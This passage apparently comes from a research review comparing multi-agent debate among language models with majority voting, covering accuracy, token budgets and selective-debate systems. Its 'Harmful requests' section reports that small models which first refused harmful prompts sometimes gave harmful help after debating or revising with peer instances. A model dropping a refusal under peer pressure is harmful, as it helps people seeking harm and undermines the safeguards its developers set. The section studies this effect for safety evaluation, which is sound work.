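| Two models, stronger one twice | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 |
| Two models, weaker one twice | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 |
| Four models, weakest one twice | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 |

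Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. The four-model teams had five instances, so they were compared with a vote over 15 answers. They tied with the vote overall, but teams with two instances of the weakest model beat it by 2.80 points on MMLU (interval 0.90 to 4.60). That was the only significant win for debate among 20 combinations of team type and test, and with so many comparisons, one could easily occur by chance.

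Teams with stronger members were more accurate. In debate, all-strong teams scored 93.7%, all-middling teams 87.0% and all-weak teams 75.6%. Debate significantly beat the vote only in the all-strong teams, by 0.44 points. This gain fits the idea that better models are better at recognising a good argument, but it comes from eight teams. Its confidence interval also accounts only for variation between teams, not between questions.

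Even these teams do not clearly beat the strongest-member baseline. Voting over nine answers from Qwen3.5-27B, one of the best models in the pool, averaged 93.5% on the same four tests. The eight all-strong teams averaged 93.2% when they voted and 93.7% when they debated. Three copies of Qwen3.5-27B debating each other averaged 94.5%.

Mixing models helped more when the models were weaker. On the two knowledge tests, a debate among weaker models beat its best member's single answer by at least ten points in 19 cases. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average and voting gained 16.4. Combining several weak models can therefore be well worthwhile, but voting is enough to get the benefit.

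Debate did correct some errors. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong majorities from round 1, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. Some of the mixed teams' corrections were probably easy, because a wrong majority of two weak models may face a strong one that has the answer. A vote over nine samples, without debate, can also overturn a wrong majority among the first three.

A vote can do even better by giving accurate models more weight. The standard weight for a model with accuracy p on questions with K options is log[p(K − 1)/(1 − p)]. With four options, a model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 2.48 and one that is right 40% of the time gets 0.69, so the stronger model's vote counts 3.6 times as much. With this formula, the votes led the three-model debates by 1.11 points instead of 1.04, and the four-model debates by a significant 0.51. Weighting each vote by the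 model's accuracy instead increased the lead over the three-model debates to 1.35 points. Unlike plain debate, both schemes require questions with known answers to measure accuracy beforehand.

*M3MAD-Bench* also found little benefit from mixing models in a debate. Most of its mixed teams, which used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored between the worst and best same-model teams.

### Calling a second model only when the first one's answers disagree

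If a vote captures most of what a second model offers, the next saving is to avoid calling that model when it isn't needed. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, call their method for this ModelSwitch. It divides a budget of samples equally among the models and starts with the strongest:

1. The first model answers the question several times, for example eight times out of a budget of 16.
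2. If all the answers are the same, the software returns that answer and stops.
3. Otherwise, the next model uses its share of the budget, and so on.
4. If no model before the last one is unanimous, a vote over all the samples decides. Models with more consistent answers and a better record get more weight.

The method works because consistent answers are usually right, which held for all six models Chen and colleagues examined. With two models and a plain vote, stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy, since the second model's eight answers could at most tie with the first model's eight.

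With Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini and a budget of 16, ModelSwitch used 9.2 samples per question on GSM8K and 13.4 on MMLU-Pro, so the first model's answers all agreed on about 85% of the GSM8K questions but only about a third of the MMLU-Pro ones. Across six tests, it saved an average of 34% of the samples. On MathBench, ModelSwitch scored 79.7%, compared with 75.3% for a vote over 16 answers from Gemini alone and 72.7% for the same vote with GPT-4o-mini alone. Single-model votes that stop early saved about as many samples but were generally less accurate.

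This is good evidence for using a second model, because ModelSwitch beat the stronger model even when that model had at least as large a budget. Pooling samples from two models can produce the right answer even when voting over either model's samples alone would not. Suppose each model gives the right answer 40% of the time, but one gives wrong answer A 50% of the time and B 10%, while the other gives B 50% of the time and A 10%. With many samples from only one model, the vote returns a wrong answer. With equal numbers of samples from both, the right answer wins with 40% of the vote, against 30% each for A and B.

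Shared errors remove this advantage, and the paper's mathematical condition for success doesn't account for them. Suppose one model gives the right answer 50% of the time and a particular wrong answer, A, 45% of the time, while the other gives the right answer 40% of the time and A 60% of the time. The pair meets the condition as printed, yet A wins the pooled vote by 52.5% to 45%.

Chen and colleagues also compared ModelSwitch with debate at 15 samples per question. These are the MMLU-Pro results:

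| Method | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 1 | 53.0% |
| Debate | 1 | 47.6% |
| Debate | 2 | 44.0% |
| ReConcile (debate with confidence-weighted votes) | 3 | 49.6% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 3 | 52.6% |
| ModelSwitch | 3 | 63.2% |

The debates in the second and third rows used fewer models than ModelSwitch, so the fairest comparisons are with ReConcile and mixture-of-agents, which used the same three models. ModelSwitch scored more than ten points higher than either, and none of its instances read another's answer.

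The size of that lead is suspicious, though. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.8% with a single chain of thought in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 64.8% in *M3MAD-Bench*. Debate with the same model scored 62.8% and 68.0%, respectively. In the study that found this lead, no single model scored above 53%. The questions may have been harder, or the software may have missed some right answers, which could hurt some methods more than others. On two of the six tests, one of the other multi-model methods came first.

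### Right answers abandoned after reading weaker models

Wynn and colleagues studied what happens when the members of a team differ widely in ability. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini alone was right 82.6% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 55.6% and Mistral 7B 34.0%. The table compares a vote over each team's three first answers with the vote after two exchanges:

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
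| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0% | 82.6 → 81.0% | 93.6 → 94.6% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4% | 82.8 → 80.8% | 93.4 → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4% | 65.8 → 58.8% | 90.2 → 87.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8% | 40.0 → 28.0% | 61.0 → 64.8% |

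Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 cases, although the debates used three times as many responses as the votes. Many of the changes are within the margin of error (each test had 100 questions, repeated with five random seeds), but accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell for every team. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, no mixed debate beat a single answer from GPT-4o-mini, which scored 74.8% and 82.6%.

This is a hard setting for debate because, by the formula above, GPT-4o-mini would have to accept right answers about nine times as readily as wrong ones to gain from reading Mistral on MMLU. But instances in these experiments changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other instance agreed with it. Telling the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not help, and in many cases they abandoned right answers more often.

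The scores before debate are not pure majority votes. On GSM8K, one GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Mistral scored 90.2%, but Mistral is right only 34.2% of the time, so the right answer can have had two or more votes on at most about 68% of the questions. On the other questions the group got right, all three answers must have differed and the tie must have gone to GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model.

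### Two reasoning models with unequal powers of persuasion

The results look much better for debate when the two models are closer in ability. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One question was whether talent affects effort among students at elite institutions, given that the two are negatively correlated there. The answer is no, because selecting students for either quality creates the correlation.

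One model, chosen at random, answers first, and the other looks for flaws in its answer. If they agree, the debate ends. Otherwise, they exchange at most two more responses. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. The post-debate figures seem to cover the debates that each model opened. The biggest gains came on counterfactual questions (about what would have happened if something had been different), where Qwen3 rose from 71.5% to 80.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 67.9% to 80.0%.

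The stronger model gained over five points from reading a weaker one. The gap between them was small, and by the same formula, Qwen3 only had to accept right answers 1.5 times as readily as wrong ones to benefit. The yes-or-no format also meant that exactly one model was right whenever the two disagreed.

DeepSeek-R1 conceded more often than Qwen3, likely in part because it gave little argument for its answers. Its debate responses had a median length of 249 characters, compared with 739 for Qwen3, and more than a fifth had 100 characters or fewer, sometimes just "yes" or "no". Its private reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's, but the software passed on only the final response. A model can therefore lose an argument it should have won because its reasons never reach the other model. Both models also conceded more often to opponents that stated high confidence, although stated confidence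 was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

The response counts that Vamosi reports work out at only about 2.2 calls per question, because most debates ended with the second model agreeing. But the paper has no voting baseline. Three votes from Qwen3 would have taken only slightly more calls. If Qwen3 were equally likely to be right on every question, the majority answer would score 93.3%, and if it made the same mistakes every time, the majority answer would score 84.2%. The debates averaged about 88.4%, so they could have beaten such a vote or lost to it. The paper also has no debate between two copies of Qwen3, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the instruction to look for flaws.

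### What a reference answer is worth

A model gains the most from reading a stronger model's answer, but this often helps the user little. In the Göttingen experiments, the small Llama model did far better when it combined the large one's answers than when it worked alone. But a user who already has the large model's answers can return one of them or take a vote, which scored almost as well in those experiments. Using a weaker model to revise a strong answer makes sense only if the revision is better than the original.

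The best partner is a model of similar accuracy that makes different mistakes. Voting seems to capture most of that benefit, judging by ModelSwitch and the 80 mixed teams, and there is little evidence that models not trained for debate gain more by reading each other's answers. Training may change this. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a mixed team of small Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models, trained to make better use of other answers, gained an average of five points from debate across four tests. But the most accurate team after debate consisted only of Qwen3 models.

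A clearly weaker model's answer is more likely to do harm in a stronger model's prompt than in a vote. The software can give the answer a small weight in a vote, but its influence in a prompt depends on how persuasive it is, and it may lead the stronger model to drop a right answer.

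## Which budgets and which questions favour debate

Voting clearly beat debate in some experiments and tied with it in others. The budget may explain part of this difference, because the answers that debating instances read can use up tokens needed for reasoning, which should matter most when the budget is small. Question difficulty may also matter. Debate has nothing to correct on an easy question. On a very hard one, the answers may vary so much that a vote is little better than a guess.

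### When reading leaves less room for reasoning

Three researchers at Deakin University developed a theory of tight budgets in *Think More or Read More?*. Each instance has a window of W tokens, which must hold both what it reads and what it writes. With n instances, a question of q tokens, messages of m tokens each and c tokens of fixed overhead, the room left for reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

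Each added instance therefore takes m tokens of reasoning from every other one. To find out how much this hurts, the researchers cut off a model's answers at limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens and measured its accuracy at each limit. The result was an S-shaped curve. Accuracy was near zero when a solution did not fit, rose steeply around the length of a typical solution, and then levelled off. They fitted it with

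accuracy = p × φ(g), where φ(g) = g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

Here p is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as the token limit grows, g₀ is the limit at which accuracy reaches half that ceiling, and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, p was 87.4%, κ was 6.9 and g₀ was 256 tokens, close to the model's median solution length of 264 tokens.

More instances also bring more votes, but their errors are correlated. The theory uses the familiar formula for the effective number of votes, n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)). With a correlation ρ of 0.35, this number can never exceed 1/0.35, or about 2.9, however many instances take part. The two effects combine in a score:

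S = δ × √n_eff

where δ is the probability that an instance gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives its most common wrong one. The group size with the highest S should be the most accurate. There is a best size because each new instance adds less to n_eff than the one before, while δ collapses once solutions no longer fit.

The table shows this calculation for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with a window of 2,000 tokens. It uses the paper's values (q = 128, m = 320, c = 64, ρ = 0.35) and assumes that 40% of the wrong answers to a question are identical, which is close to what the researchers measured.

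| Instances | Room to reason | Accuracy of each | Effective votes | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87.4% | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 2.08 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | 2.18 | −0.24 |

With five instances, each still has about twice the room a typical solution needs. A sixth leaves only 208 tokens each, and most solutions no longer fit. The best number of instances is two with a window of 1,200 tokens and six with a window of 2,320.

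### What debate needs in order to beat a vote

An independent voter reads no messages, so it keeps all 1,808 tokens regardless of how many others vote. A vote over six samples has an S of 1.22, higher than any debate in the table. In this theory, debate can beat a vote over the same number of samples only if reading raises the accuracy ceiling by some amount Δ that satisfies

Δ × φ(g) > p × [φ(g_vote) − φ(g)]

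The left side is what an instance gains from reading, and the right side is what it loses by having less room. Δ has to exceed only 0.6 percentage points for five instances in the 2,000-token window, but 7.1 points for three instances in a 1,200-token window. For six instances in the 2,000-token window, it would have to exceed 360 points, which is impossible.

The theory makes three simplifications. It gives an instance's first answer the same reduced token allowance as its revision, which puts debate at a disadvantage because there is nothing to read in round 1. The condition also assumes that the instances' errors are no more correlated after reading than before, which favours debate. Finally, the theory treats all questions as equally hard.

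### The test in 980 settings

The Deakin researchers tested the theory with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. They used seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and groups of two to eight instances, giving 980 combinations of model, benchmark, window and group size. Each debate had one exchange, so it produced twice as many responses as the vote it was compared with.

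Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. It was significantly better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%, or about five settings. If the two methods were equally good, debate would probably have been significantly better in more settings than that by chance alone.

The gap depended heavily on the window. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points on average. Much of that lead comes from settings in which the messages filled the window and the software gave each debater a minimum of 64 tokens, too few to solve almost anything. Judging by average question lengths, this happened in about a fifth of all the settings. Without those settings, voting led by 13.7 points at 1,200 tokens. With Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the gap had almost vanished at 6,000 tokens, where the best vote scored 94.1% and the best debate 93.7%, and it stayed within the noise up to 32,000 tokens.

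Most of debate's deficit against voting came from badly chosen group sizes. Across all the settings, voting averaged 69.3%, debate 55.0% and a single answer 64.5%. When each debate used the best group size for its window, debate averaged 67.8% and a vote over the same number of samples averaged 69.4%, which narrowed voting's lead from about 14 points to 1.6. Developers can estimate a good group size from single answers, without running any debates. The sizes that the theory predicted this way scored on average 1.4 points below the best choice, while always using the largest group scored 26.8 points below it.

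To see whether reading raises the ceiling, the researchers gave two models ample room and compared second answers written with and without another instance's first answer in the prompt:

| Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 49.8% | 46.0% |
| Falcon3 7B, GSM8K | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| Falcon3 7B, MMLU-Pro | 46.1% | 50.2% |

Reading helped Falcon and hurt Qwen, so it gave no reliable gain. With only two models, it is hard to know which is typical.

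Self-revision had the same problem with small windows, because the model has to reread its own draft. In the smallest window, two revisions lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 44.3 points.

With the same two models, debate beat a single long chain by 0.2 to 9.9 points, but voting gained as much over the single chain without any debate. Tran and Kiela, by contrast, had found a small advantage for the single chain. In this comparison, the models stopped on their own after about 275 tokens on GSM8K and 540 on MMLU-Pro, so a single chain did not use its larger token allowance.

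### Instances with windows of their own

The main objection to the theory is that deployed instances rarely face this trade-off. Each usually has its own context window, far larger than 6,500 tokens, and developers set the limit on its response separately. Reading other answers then adds expense and delay but doesn't reduce the tokens available for reasoning. This is equivalent to setting m to zero in the formula, which makes the largest possible group the best one under the theory. The Deakin researchers acknowledge this and note that Wunderlich and colleagues, who found a small lead for debate, gave each instance a separate context.

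The effect does occur outside their experiment. It caused the empty responses in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, where long transcripts had filled the context window. The theory describes that failure well, but it does not explain why voting still ties with debate when the context window has plenty of room. The more likely reason is that these models gain little from reading one another's responses.

### Harder mathematics problems

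In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang and colleagues tested whether debate does better on harder problems. They allowed each method up to 16 responses per problem and compared MATH500 with 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The table shows a vote over 16 samples and a debate of eight instances over two rounds, the arrangement that did best on MATH500:

| Model | MATH500, vote | MATH500, debate | AIME, vote | AIME, debate |
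|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 78.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

Voting scored slightly higher than debate on MATH500 with every model except GPT-4o-mini. On the AIME, debate scored higher with the three smallest models and lower with the other three. Yang and colleagues conclude that debate is relatively more useful for weak models on very hard problems. They suggest that when the samples give many different answers, a vote may miss the right one, but a model that reads the solutions may recognise it.

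That explanation is plausible, but it rests on very small differences. The smallest model's average score over three runs rose from 1.3 to 2.6 problems out of 60, and GPT-4o solved two fewer problems in its only run. Debate also used far more input tokens than voting, so its small leads would probably shrink at equal total tokens.

Better evidence for debate comes from cases in which only one of four instances started with the right answer. After four rounds, the group's answer was right 64% of the time. A vote over the same four first answers would give a wrong answer whenever two of the wrong ones matched, and would otherwise depend on how the software broke the tie. But the debates added as many as 12 responses to the first four, and 12 more independent samples might also have led to the right answer.

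Wunderlich and colleagues also saw larger gains on hard questions than on easy ones, but they averaged the gains over all their methods, so that result doesn't favour debate in particular.

### Harmful requests

Yang and colleagues also tried debate on prompts that ask for something harmful, with no instruction about safety. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each final response was harmful. With copies of Qwen2.5 3B, both self-revision and debate produced more harmful responses than a single answer, though the increase was usually smaller with debate. A model that refused at first sometimes gave help after revising its answer. In two cases, all the instances of the 3B model refused in round 1, but the debate still ended with a harmful response. Of the Qwen models tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest became safer through debate.

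Mixing models reversed the result. In debates between different combinations of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful responses usually fell to about that of the safest model in the group, and with Qwen and Llama it fell even lower. Llama was the safest of the three, but it did not refuse everything it should have, and it often changed its response after reading another model's refusal. Asad and colleagues also found that debate between three different models reduced unsafe responses.

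On mathematics, the same mixed groups scored below Qwen, their strongest member. The weaker models rarely solved a problem that Qwen had missed, so they could add little. Debate between different models therefore seems better suited to safety than to mathematics. These safety tests cannot show whether debate beats voting, because free-text responses cannot be matched and counted as votes.

### Choosing a method for each question

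If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could use it only where it helps. Researchers at Amazon Web Services estimated the possible gain in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*. They allowed each method at most 960 generated tokens per question. It could spend them on one answer, on three votes of up to 320 tokens each, or on a debate between two instances with a moderator. The tests were GSM8K and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages of text. The last column shows how often at least one of the three methods was right:

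| Test and model | One answer | Three votes | Debate | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

On MuSiQue, choosing the best method for each question would gain about 14 points over the best single method, but much of that gain may be impossible to capture. If two methods each had an independent 50% chance of being right on every question, at least one would be right 75% of the time. A perfect choice would then seem to gain 25 points, even though nothing could predict which method to use. Llama's results look partly like this, since debate corrected the vote on about 16% of the MuSiQue questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 12%.

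The two methods also used different numbers of tokens under the equal ceiling. With Llama on MuSiQue, the three votes typically totalled 26 generated tokens, so they contained almost no reasoning, while the debate generated 518. Debate's 3.4-point lead may simply show that reasoning helps. On GSM8K, each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer. The Deakin researchers put g₀ for a smaller Llama model on that test at 171 tokens, so many of the first answers were probably cut off, which may explain why debate scored so badly.

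The cheapest signal for choosing a method is disagreement among the three votes. These are Llama's results on the 300 MuSiQue questions:

| The three votes | Questions | Vote right | Debate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 127 | 52% | 51% |
| Two agreed | 99 | 43% | 40% |
| All differed | 74 | 16% | 35% |

Debating only when all three votes differed raised accuracy to 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, which is 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method. Neither gain is statistically significant. If the only choice is between voting and debate, this rule achieved 11% of the possible gain with Llama and 19% with Ministral. It doesn't trigger debate when most votes agree on a wrong answer, as they did on 31 of the 47 questions where debate corrected Llama's vote.

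The researchers also asked Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, then to keep or change that answer. It changed its answer in all 127 cases, including the 66 where it had been right. The prompt strongly encouraged a change, so this result is weak evidence about whether a better-worded one could work.

When three votes all differ, no answer has a majority and a tie-break decides, so almost any further evidence should help. Seven more votes, which cost as much as one debate at the paper's prices, might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test this.

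### Systems that debate only when in doubt

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of selection into a complete system, using the model's own token probabilities. A lead instance answers first. If every token of its final answer was probable enough, the software returns that answer. Otherwise, a second instance criticises the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a third instance offers hints, and then a fourth acts as an expert. These helpers have instructions not to give the answer themselves.

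The signal does carry information. On MATH500, answers whose least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH500:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Selective debate | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote over 7 | 86.4% | 5,200 |
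| Full debate | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Vote over 5 selective debates | 88.0% | 5,400 |

Selective debate used less than a tenth of the tokens of full debate and was much more accurate. The last row is the most useful for a comparison at equal budgets, because it used nearly the same number of tokens as the plain vote. It scored 1.6 points higher, but that is eight questions out of 500 and could be chance. There is also some reason to doubt the scoring. GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% on MATH500 but 79.8% on a set of only the hardest MATH problems, when one would expect the reverse. The prompt demanded a plain number as the final answer, but many MATH answers are expressions.

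The vote used seven samples on every question, even when the model was confident from the start. A fairer comparison would be a vote that draws extra samples only when the first answer looks doubtful, but Yoa and colleagues did not run one. With GPT-4.1-mini, selective debate ran on 22.6% of the questions and added about 800 tokens per question averaged over all questions, or about 3,500 tokens for each doubtful one. That is enough for three or four more independent answers of average length.

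Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, train a small classifier to decide when to debate. In a single response, the model answers, argues against its own answer, and states its confidence in both positions. The software extracts 41 features from this text, such as hedging words and sentence complexity, and the classifier estimates whether a debate is worthwhile. The researchers trained it on two datasets that they did not use for testing. These are some of the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the average tokens per question, input included, in brackets:

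| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6% (653) | 86.8% (764) | 71.3% (618) |
| Vote over 5 | 77.3% (3,482) | 88.2% (3,772) | 74.5% (3,622) |
| Full debate | 81.9% (4,034) | 89.5% (3,348) | 76.4% (3,446) |
| Selective debate | 82.0% (1,300) | 89.2% (1,010) | 84.8% (1,025) |

Across six tests, three of them with images, selective debate used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than full debate. The paper's headline figure of 92% comes from comparing selective debate with GroupDebate, which uses more tokens, on medical exam questions from MedQA.

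The classifier did surprisingly well on GSM8K. It triggered a debate on 22% of the questions, and about three-quarters of those debates turned a wrong answer into a right one. In the Amazon experiment, debate corrected only 16 of the 74 MuSiQue questions on which Llama's votes all differed. One possible explanation is that many of Gemini's wrong answers on GSM8K were not mistakes in reasoning. The same model scored 88.4% with one answer per question in Yoa and colleagues' tests on GSM-Symbolic, a set of reworded GSM8K problems. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so some answers may have been cut off or unreadable. A classifier could easily detect those, and a fresh sample could fix them as well as a debate.

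The vote may also have been weak, because its five samples would have been nearly identical if the default temperature of 0 applied to it. The paper's five rival methods did not include a vote that drew extra samples only on doubtful questions.

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between two different models to decide whether to debate. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B each answer the question, and if their answers match, the software returns that answer. If not, they debate until they agree, reach a fixed number of rounds, or spend two rounds in a row either repeating their positions or swapping them. If they still disagree, more instances join for a weighted vote. Some answer from scratch, and a larger number judge a summary of the debate.

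Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing debate methods, with substantially fewer tokens. On GPQA, their system scored 54.0%, against 51.0% for the best rival system that used both models, a lead of about six questions. Votes using only Qwen or only Llama scored 41.9% and 47.0%. But those votes used only about three times as many tokens as a single answer and didn't combine the two models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from debate rather than from adding a second model.

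ModelSwitch, the method of Chen and colleagues, is closer to the missing baseline. Like these selective debate systems, it uses extra tokens only on doubtful questions, but it involves no debate. Comparing it with one of them at an equal token budget would show whether doubtful questions need debate or only more samples.

### Which models these results cover

Most of the evidence on budgets and difficulty comes from small or older models. The Deakin experiments used models of up to 12 billion parameters, and the Amazon ones used models of up to 8 billion. Yang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4o, and the selective systems ran mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

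Other equal-budget comparisons covered a slightly wider range of models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* included a model with 109 billion parameters and several small reasoning models. Tran and Kiela used Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not compare debate with a majority vote. None of these studies compared debate with a vote at equal tokens using one of the strongest reasoning models of 2026, or a large model that could look things up or run code during the debate.

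Results from small models may not carry over to reasoning models, because the share of tokens spent reading other responses can differ. In the worked example, a message of 320 tokens was longer than a typical solution. Suppose a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens before it answers and passes on only a 500-token explanation. Reading seven such messages would add only 3,500 tokens to those 20,000, so debate would use slightly more tokens than a vote with the same number of responses. If the instances passed on their full reasoning, seven messages would add 140,000 tokens, and debate would again use far more tokens than the vote.
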